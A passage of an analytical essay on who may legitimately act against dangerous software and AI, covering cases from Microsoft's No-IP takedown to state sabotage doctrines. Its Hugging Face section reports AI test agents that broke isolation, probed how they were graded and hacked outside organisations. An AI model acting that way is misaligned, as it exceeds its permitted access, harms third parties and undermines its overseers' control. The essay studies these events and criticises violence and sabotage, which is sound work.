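On 30 June 2014 Microsoft obtained an order from a federal judge in Nevada authorising its action against No-IP. But Microsoft chose the target, designed the plan and carried it out, and the judge heard only Microsoft's side.

No-IP lets people reach a home camera or a small server under a fixed name even when its numerical address changes. Criminals were using the service to control infected computers, and Microsoft said they had infected more than 7.4 million Windows users (Lemos, 2014, *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*). A court order gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's internet domains. Microsoft planned to block just over 18,000 names linked to the criminals and let all other traffic through.

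When Microsoft took over internet domains to shut down criminal networks, the networks went offline, but so did nearly five million unrelated names, according to the digital-rights group EFF. That was about 270 for each name Microsoft meant to block. Its servers apparently could not cope with the traffic. Microsoft returned the domains after two days, although the last users were offline for nearly a week.

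According to No-IP (2014), 1.8 million innocent customers were affected. One was a student whose newly published mobile game stopped working. He received bad reviews and nearly failed a course that would have cost him $2,000 to repeat. Another used No-IP to watch over his elderly father through cameras that allowed the father to live more independently. Microsoft apologised to the customers and accepted in a settlement that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved with the criminals. No-IP's account of the settlement does not mention compensation for customers.

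Stopping criminals who had infected 7.4 million people might have justified a few days of disruption if there had been no better way. But EFF argues that No-IP could have corrected Microsoft's mistakes if it had known about the case. EFF accepts that Microsoft may have had good reason to keep the plan secret from the criminals, but sees none for keeping it from No-IP. Microsoft therefore caused harm that it could probably have avoided, and neither a lesser-evil justification nor a court order excuses that. EFF is not neutral, since its writer was one of the customers cut off, but Microsoft's quick reversal supports much of the criticism.

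The Conficker group closed websites without a court order and seems to have harmed far fewer people than the court-approved action against No-IP. But most of the addresses Conficker generated belonged to nobody, whereas No-IP's domains were full of legitimate users, so the comparison does not show that private action is safer than legally authorised action. It does show that a court's approval offers little protection when the judge cannot hear from anyone who knows what might go wrong. In the release case, a judge who approved the block without hearing from the hospitals might not know that patients depended on the agent.

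### The Grok images

In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Users could upload a photograph of someone and tell Grok to undress them. Governments responded within days, each on its own, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

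Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, though each had authority only within its own borders. Britain and France opened or widened investigations, and French investigators raided the Paris offices of X, the social network that carries Grok. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok.

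Several American senators wrote to Apple and Google, asking them to remove X from their app stores. The two companies had no public mandate, but they control how most people install apps on their phones. Just Security records no removal. The senators were requesting a refusal of service, the second of the five responses, although refusals by both companies would have had much the same effect as an agreement between them. Removal would have been a blunt measure, since most people use X for other things and could still have reached it through a web browser. It would have been easier to defend if Apple and Google had first given xAI a short deadline to disable the feature and threatened to remove the app otherwise.

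xAI stopped Grok from making such images in places where they were illegal. Just Security regards this as the least the company could do and concludes that nobody effectively stopped the harm. This is a little too harsh, because the pressure did change the product in some countries. But a national ban protects people badly against this kind of harm. A woman in Malaysia gains little from it if somebody in another country can still upload her photograph. The victims had no say in how xAI drew its boundaries, and people in Malaysia and Indonesia who used Grok for harmless purposes lost access to it as well.

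The governments that acted had a clear legal basis at home, and almost nobody defends sexual images of children, but no government could stop Grok everywhere. The EU's ban on systems that make such images took effect only in December 2026, about a year after Grok began producing them.

Just Security proposes a network of national AI safety institutes that would exchange information within 24 to 48 hours when a harm crosses borders. Countries would also promise one another to respond within their existing legal powers. This would help most where a regulator has the power to act but does not know about the danger. It would do little in a country like the developer's in the release case, where nobody has the legal power to stop an AI system.

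### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which helps people who want to repair or exploit them. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. A commentator in UN Today puts the number of organisations at around 40, while Perez, citing Anthropic's May update, puts it at roughly 50 and says the company planned to add more.

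Anthropic could restrict the model because nobody else had it. It was withholding its own product, so it infringed nobody's rights and hardly needed authorisation. It also gave up revenue and provided free usage credits. The main argument for the restriction is that defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools. The writer in UN Today thought openly available equivalents might be less than a year away, which makes the delay temporary but the extra months valuable.

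The same writer objects that a private company chose who would get access, with "No government mandate. No international oversight. No national accountability." This objection concerns who made the decision, so it would apply even if every choice had been sensible. Organisations Anthropic did not select had to wait until others shared their findings or repaired the software that the unselected organisations used. Small hospitals and developing countries with weak cyber-defences are especially likely to have to wait.

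Anthropic could reply that others besides the organisations it selected also benefited, since everyone who installs a company's repair to a widely used program is safer. This is a good reason to start with companies whose software many people use, but a weaker reason to favour one bank or electricity company over another, because each mostly protects itself and its own customers.

Anthropic was rather like a drug company with a scarce vaccine. The company may keep the vaccine off the open market if careless use would be dangerous, but it should not decide alone which hospitals receive it. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to favour some organisations, since partners that learned to rely on its model might become paying customers. It could have met much of the objection by publishing its criteria, letting any organisation apply, and asking an independent panel to choose.

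Public authorities became more involved later. Perez says that Anthropic worked with the government to run the programme through which it shared Claude Mythos 5 in June. This provided some of the missing oversight, but only from one country, and that country's government issued its directive against foreign users three days later.

### Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face's security staff and its own AI agents stopped the July 2026 intrusion before anyone knew it came from OpenAI. Perez describes no harm to outsiders from their response.

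OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents in its test isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Outside investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated program was grading them. Hugging Face could not have guessed this, but a company can shut out an intruder without knowing the intruder's purpose. It would need to know much more before acting against the source of the intrusion.

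The defence did not protect anyone else. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their agents had also hacked companies during tests in which the agents had internet access by mistake, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations, which the company did not name. Other possible victims therefore depended on the developers to investigate their own AI systems and report honestly what they found.

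Hugging Face's response easily passes the tests of legitimacy because it was necessary, proportionate and in self-defence. The harder questions of accountability concern the developers. OpenAI promised stricter requirements throughout a model's life and more isolated testing environments. Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks a model when it appears to be trying to escape a test. Meta said it would investigate and publish its findings. These steps are sensible, but each company chose its own remedy, and Hugging Face, as the victim, had no formal say in whether OpenAI's changes were enough.

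### The companies' letter of August 2026

On 27 August more than 100 organisations published an open letter on defending against AI-assisted cyberattacks. OpenAI led the effort, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*, and the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large security companies. Within days, more than 200 organisations had signed.

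The letter, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, warns that such attacks will become far more widespread "in the coming months". The signatories ask governments to share intelligence and pay for cyber-defence, "starting with essential services that lack the staff or budget to act" (quoted by DW). They also ask the leading AI developers to provide training, practical help, "significant funding" and access to their models. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that they name no sums.

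Signing the Collective Cyber Defense letter required no mandate and harmed nobody, so the main test is whether the letter achieved anything. The signatories endorsed three measures of progress: how much of an organisation's equipment its defences cover, how quickly it contains an attack, and whether its repairs work. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), a commentary on the news site CyberScoop, points out that they set no binding targets. It suggests that corporate customers enforce the measures by asking suppliers for the figures before buying. A large bank could do this effectively, but a small clinic has little influence over its software suppliers.

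OpenAI has since taken one step that fits the letter's aims. In November it announced it would work with NATO to find software vulnerabilities, analyse threats and respond faster to attacks, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China*. However, UNN does not connect this work with the letter, and NATO was already expanding its cyber-defence. NATO is also a military alliance of mostly wealthy countries, so helping it does little for the underfunded public services that the signatories wanted to put first.

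The leading signatories also have an interest in how people see the problem. Security companies would profit from more spending on defence. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both companies helped create the wider danger. They should pay a substantial share of the cost, by the ordinary standard that people who contribute to a danger owe more than bystanders. Because the letter gives no figures, the two companies can decide for themselves how much to pay.

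### What gave each actor its power

| Case | Source of power | Who examined the action |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Control of the signatories' own experiments, and their reputations | Journalists at the conference |
| Conficker | Control of the internet's address system | The Rendon Group, in a report published two years later |
| No-IP | A court order | The judge beforehand, then No-IP and EFF |
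| Grok | National law, within each country's borders | Each country's own institutions, in principle |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Sole possession of the model | Commentators with no power over the selection |
| Hugging Face | Ownership of the systems under attack | METR and Redwood Research, which looked mainly at OpenAI's agents |
| The August letter | None over anyone else | Nobody formally |

Seven well-known cases cannot show how often private action succeeds, because people remember dramatic successes and failures and may never hear of a danger that a company quietly averted or ignored. Perez's incident data give a better idea of frequency, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in under 3% of his cases. Much of the evidence also comes from parties with a stake in the story, such as Berg, the Conficker members and No-IP. But the cases can show what is possible. In the Conficker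 group, competitors cooperated quickly across more than 100 countries without a treaty.

In most of the cases, groups acted on their own work or systems. The biologists suspended their own experiments, Anthropic withheld its own model, and Hugging Face defended its own systems. The Conficker group and Microsoft went further by taking over other people's internet addresses, and both cut off innocent users. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, wants companies to limit themselves to defence. It asks governments to reject private "hack back", in which the victim of an attack attacks systems that belong to others.

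None of the seven cases involved a group of companies jointly cutting off a competitor's AI system. The senators' request to Apple and Google came closest, though neither company competes with X mainly as a social network. So the cases offer some support for warnings, individual refusals and self-defence, but they provide much less evidence about the joint block in the release case. The Conficker group is the best guide to organising a joint block, though its target was a criminal's worm that nobody had a legitimate reason to use.

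How fast a group acted depended more on what its members controlled than on how many it had. Hugging Face could act at once because it ran the systems under attack. The Conficker group moved fast when it consisted of a few companies that controlled the addresses, but by late March 2009 its mailing list had at least 300 people and was too unwieldy for major decisions. The more than 200 signatories of the August letter had no power over anyone else. In the release case, the two hosting sites and three cloud companies could therefore achieve more in the first few days than a much larger group that controlled nothing the agent needed. They would also be the most able to do harm by mistake.

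### How the actors answered for what they did

No-IP, an established company with millions of customers and a clear grievance against one opponent, got its domains back within two days and a settlement soon afterwards. A person whose website the Conficker group had closed could only ask the group to restore it. An organisation outside Project Glasswing might never learn whether early access would have prevented an attack. The patients in the release case would be in a similar position unless the hospitals spoke for them.

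An actor can also escape scrutiny when someone else is more obviously at fault. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents rather than Hugging Face, and the interviews about Conficker dealt mainly with how to beat the next worm. Hugging Face had done little that needed scrutiny, but the Conficker group had closed legitimate websites. Its report does not give the number, so nobody can tell whether the group took enough care.

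The Conficker members recommended that future groups keep clear records from the start, adopt a formal way of making decisions, and hire two or three people to keep track of the work. A group that blocked an AI agent should do all of this. The Conficker members' main recommendations did not include an independent body to hear complaints from innocent users, who in the release case would include patients who urgently need treatment.

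## Could sabotage or force ever be justified?

None of the groups in the seven cases attacked anyone or broke into a system to destroy it. However, prosecutors say that in April 2026 a 20-year-old from Texas threw a petrol bomb at the gate of OpenAI head Sam Altman's San Francisco home, allegedly because he feared AI. He then allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*.

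Nobody was reported hurt. The man was carrying a document about "our impending extinction" (Newsmax, *Attempted Murder Charge in Attack on OpenAI CEO Home*, 2026), and prosecutors charged him with attempting to kill Altman and a security guard. In June, police were looking for a possible accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). A judge set a date for the preliminary hearing in July (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which both campaign against dangerous AI, condemned the attack. PauseAI said the man had posted about 34 messages on its forum, none of them an explicit call to violence.

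### Yudkowsky on lawful and unlawful force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has long warned that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would probably kill everyone. Some of his opponents say that anyone who believes this should favour violence. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) answers them with two arguments.

One is that violence by individuals is unpredictable, because nobody can know who might attack them or what would prevent it. He accepts that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who refuse to pay their taxes, then refuse to pay the fine, and then resist prison may end up shot. But in a well-run state, people know the rules and can avoid this by paying, and the force comes from a short list of sources, such as the country and the city.

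The other argument is that private violence would not work. A superintelligence built in one country could kill people in any other, so a ban has to apply everywhere. If one company closed, its competitors would buy the chips it no longer needed. Yudkowsky expects that Google would replace Demis Hassabis if he tried to shut down Google DeepMind. Stopping 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, rather than save 5% of the victims.

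Yudkowsky wants a treaty that confines the specialised chips to a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country built a secret data centre and diplomacy failed, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. He would make this threat even to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, and he doubts it would retaliate with them.

His distinction works less well here. Announcing a threat clearly makes the force predictable and avoidable, but not lawful. Protection racketeers also tell shopkeepers exactly what to pay and what will happen if they don't. A country that never joined the treaty has not accepted its rules, so the treaty's members would need some other legal basis for attacking that country.

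A commenter on the essay objects that lawful force and state force are not always the same. The commenter argues that the English Parliament's cause in its war against Charles I was legitimate because the king was violating established norms. This is a fair objection to treating whatever a state does as lawful, but it does little to justify a lone attacker, because Parliament was a recognised assembly that could debate, negotiate and answer for what its army did.

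### Would private violence be wrong even if it worked?

Yudkowsky mainly argues that violence fails, because he thinks this should persuade even people who don't care about the moral objections. He cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements achieve their aims more often. One commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another replied that successful violent groups can intimidate people into not calling them violent, which would distort the record.

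An attacker might also hope to frighten every executive in the industry instead of removing one. It seems more likely that the companies would hire guards, become more secretive and gain public sympathy. But the case against attacking people should not depend on this prediction.

The argument that violence is wrong because another company would take over is also weaker in the release case than in Yudkowsky's. He fears a race among many developers, whereas the danger in the release case comes from one agent. If that argument were the only objection to violence, violence against this developer might seem acceptable.

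There are other reasons to reject violence against the developer's staff. The developer's forfeiture of its rights might justify switching off its server, but not injuring the people who work there. Someone who attacks an employee to frighten the company into withdrawing a model is using the employee's suffering to pressure others, which would be wrong even if the company gave in.

Druzin and colleagues explain that human-rights law typically permits governments to use lethal force to prevent an imminent threat to life, and that European law requires the force to be "absolutely necessary". Under these rules, a police officer could not shoot an executive over a 20% chance that a model will cause a disaster later. It would be strange to allow a private citizen, who has less training and no supervision, to do so.

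A moral rule also has to work when mistaken people follow it. Suppose a rule let people attack anyone they sincerely believed was about to cause a catastrophe. If one adult in a million wrongly believed this about somebody, a country with 250 million adults would have 250 people who thought themselves entitled to attack, and nobody could undo their mistakes. Yudkowsky's point about predictability also applies, because people would live in fear of such attackers whether or not the attacks achieved anything.

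These reasons do not rule out all private force. A passer-by may restrain someone about to attack a stranger, but AI company staff who have published a risky model pose no such immediate threat.

### Striking back at intruders

Sabotaging a computer need not injure anyone, so it is easier to defend than violence, but it is still generally a crime. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorised access to computers, and neither has a general exception for victims of hacking. A company may disconnect an intruder and change its passwords, but it may not break into the computer the attack came from. Self-defence is meant to end an attack, and locking the intruder out usually does that.

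Some people want to let companies strike back against hackers, because police rarely catch hackers who work abroad and the victim is often the first to see where the stolen data went. Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have protected victims from prosecution if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, provided they notified the FBI first and did not destroy other people's data.

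The main objection is that victims often can't tell whom they are striking. Hackers commonly work through computers they have taken over, so a company that retaliates might disable a hospital's server, or hit a foreign government's computer and start a dispute that its own government has to settle. Hugging Face would have run the same risks if it had retaliated in July instead of only locking the intruders out.

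AI agents strengthen both sides of this argument. They can act much faster than the police, so waiting for help may do more harm. But in the release case the agent runs on the computers of people who use it for ordinary work, and some of them may not know what else it does. If defensive agents could strike back automatically, they might also do so against each other before any person understood what was happening.

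A court can sometimes authorise action quickly and still supervise it. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed malicious code that hackers had planted on hundreds of private servers in the United States. A judge had approved the operation under ordinary search-warrant rules, and the FBI did not have to tell the owners beforehand. This suggests that a government may be able to act against some dangerous software without a law on AI. But a warrant to delete the agent would be harder to justify, because its users installed it themselves and some depend on it. The judge should hear from those users first if there is time, since Microsoft's action against No-IP went wrong partly because nobody had asked No-IP.

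### One decisive act

Some researchers who worry about superintelligence have proposed a much larger step than striking back, which they call a pivotal act. A careful developer that reached very powerful AI first would use it to stop everyone else from building an unsafe version. The *Pivotal act* entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, defines the term as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately narrow, to stop people from applying the term to every useful project. Curing cancer would not count, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Blocking the agent in the release case would not count either, since another developer could publish a similar one the next day.

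Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, describes an argument he had heard from dozens of people. According to this argument, advanced AI could kill everyone unless its makers take extreme care. If the first careful developer leaves other projects running, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. The careful developer should therefore use its AI to destroy the others' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps but denies that they lead to the third. A company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before it had such a powerful AI. It could show these to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology, so one company would not have to do the whole job alone.

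He also thinks that merely planning a pivotal act does harm. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. These people would find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and eventually with each other. Competitors would learn of the plan from departing staff, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and respond by racing harder and taking more risks. If the company got the powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

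Critch does want humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI system escapes onto the internet, but he objects to AI developers planning and building them. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many actors could bring about the same change together by making the whole internet much more secure and spreading emergency shutdown devices around the world.

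One commenter replied that people favour pivotal acts because they expect other institutions not to care, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The events of 2026 give each side some support. As Critch predicted, governments paid attention once AI models proved able to break into computers. But the main American response, the September accord, was voluntary.

Even someone who has lost hope in governments has a reason to reject the plan, because it depends on an AI that its makers can trust to attack other people's computers and do nothing else. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, which makes it less likely that any developer has such a system. A company that could control its AI that well would also have a safe method to offer its competitors, who might respond better to that offer than to an attack.

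### Sabotage as deterrence

States already sabotage one another's weapons programmes. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would do the same to rivals' AI projects. They expect that the first country to control superintelligence could dominate the others, so a country that saw a rival getting close would disable the rival's project, perhaps with a cyberattack and in the extreme with missiles. If each country knows this, none will make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

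Nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first, as a preventive measure. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right safeguards could turn these threats into a stable arrangement.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that mutual sabotage would be stable. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it is hard to say which step should trigger an attack. A commenter who defends the proposal suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which would take months and be visible to rivals. But companies may also automate their research gradually, so this line could be just as hard to see.

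Dangerous projects are also hard to detect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the United States might see China stockpiling chips and prepare to sabotage what it takes to be a bid for superintelligence, when China is only building a national cloud-computing service. Spies could also miss a real advance. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that owed much to better algorithms, which are harder to track than chips or data centres. Each side might also strike early because it expects the other to.

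An attack could then escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would deter nobody. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if all the important parties already believe in it. But it accepts that the danger of escalation also rises if countries simply race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. So these critics have shown that MAIM is dangerous, but not that it is more dangerous than an unrestrained race.

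Historical precedents give limited support for sabotage or force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran continued to enrich uranium after the cyberattacks. Wildeford and Delaney expect that AI development would also continue after an attack, since a country can rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere.

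MAIM also faces an objection about legitimacy. Wildeford and Delaney note that most people regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. The proposal would have to change that view. A state would usually attack because of a rival's power, so it might target an AI system that was safe for everyone else. Fear of losing control of AI could also motivate sabotage, which is closer to protecting people. But the attacking state would still be judging its own case, without the advance agreement and independent review that Buchanan and Keohane would require.

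Other proposals try to remove the reason for attacking. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure countries that fear it would use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, because a country that can withstand an attack gives its rivals less reason to try one. Unlike sabotage between great powers, stronger defences would also help against a careless release.

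### What a state could plead in law

A state that sabotages a computer abroad may violate the other country's sovereignty, and a state that bombs a data centre there breaches the UN Charter's ban on force unless an exception applies. A state could try three legal defences. The conditions for the last two come mainly from the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001.

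| Plea | Main conditions | Could a predicted AI harm meet them? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack that has begun or, on a common but disputed view, is about to; a necessary and proportionate response | Hardly ever |
| Countermeasures | An earlier breach of international law by the other state; normally a request to stop first; proportionate and, where possible, reversible steps; no force | Not by itself, because there must already be a breach |
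| Necessity | A grave and imminent danger to an essential interest; no other way to avert it; no serious damage to another state's essential interests; no contribution to the danger by the state that pleads it | Perhaps, if the evidence is very strong |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on self-defence, arguing that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act before anyone builds a superintelligence, for example by sabotaging development or destroying hardware. This is a very broad reading of self-defence. In the nineteenth century the American statesman Daniel Webster said that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", and leave no time to deliberate. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously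 condemned the attack. Publishing a risky civilian program is even further from an armed attack than building that reactor was.

The draft would work better as a form of consent, in which member countries agree in advance to let the others inspect or disable their data centres. But members can't consent for a country that stays out, so Yudkowsky's strike on North Korea would probably need the Security Council's approval.

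A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending a trade agreement, that a state uses to make another state meet its obligations. A private developer's conduct does not automatically put its government in breach, but the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In the release case, the agent already breaks into outside systems. If some of these are in one of the two foreign states, and the developer's government knows this and does nothing, the foreign state may have a case for countermeasures. That case would rest on the break-ins that have already happened, not on the 20% forecast. The foreign state still could not delete the agent from a hospital's server in a third country, because that country had done nothing wrong.

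The plea of necessity best suits a predicted harm. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in international waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil after other methods had failed, and no state protested. But in 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube for fear of environmental damage. The court said that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain enough, and found Hungary's fears too uncertain. The International Law Commission allows some uncertainty if the available evidence clearly establishes the danger.

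A known 20% chance of serious harm to 10,000 people might meet that standard, though a court could reasonably disagree. A plea of necessity would still fail if the ten actors had a milder option. Necessity also cannot excuse an act of aggression, so it might cover a limited cyber-operation but not an air raid on another country's data centre. A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay compensation.

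### The just-war tests in the release case

Even a legal attack could be wrong. Under just-war theory, force must be a last resort, be proportionate and have a reasonable prospect of success, among other conditions. One of the two foreign states might, for example, consider attacking data centres where people run the agent.

The state could not yet call this a last resort. A state doesn't have to try every alternative, but it must try those that have a realistic chance of working and leave enough time. The joint block would halve the danger without violence. The state could also order its own companies to stop supplying the agent and help likely victims secure their computers.

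If the ten actors do impose the block, a 10% risk remains, and the state may count only the additional people an attack would protect when judging whether it is proportionate. Suppose the attack would lower the risk from 10% to 9%, sparing an expected 100 people from serious harm. If it also had a one in a thousand chance of starting a war that killed a million people, it would cause an expected 1,000 deaths, not counting anyone in the buildings. A cyber-operation that injured nobody and carried almost no risk of war could pass the proportionality test more easily, although it might still cut off patients who depend on the agent.

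Sabotage or force is unlikely to succeed because people have copied the weights. If there were 100 copies and the state had a 99% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, it would have a 37% chance of destroying them all. With 1,000 copies, the chance would be about one in 23,000. Anyone with a surviving copy could make more at almost no expense.

An attack that destroyed only some of the copies might still reduce the damage. But it would mostly destroy the copies that are easiest to find, such as those that hospitals and ordinary businesses run openly. Criminals are more likely to hide theirs. Destroying 90% of the copies could therefore remove much less than 90% of the danger while harming many responsible users.

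An attack before publication, when only the developer had the weights, would have been much more likely to succeed. But outsiders would have had less evidence of the danger then, and the developer might still have changed its mind. By the time people had seen the agent break into computers, it was too late to destroy every copy.

A state could more easily justify a narrow act of sabotage. Suppose the agent is attacking a hospital's computers from a server abroad, and the host country has been asked to stop the attack but has not done so. The government of the hospital's country might then be justified in disabling the server for a few hours, provided nobody else depends on it. The aim is only to protect one hospital, so this has a good chance of working even if thousands of other copies of the agent survive.
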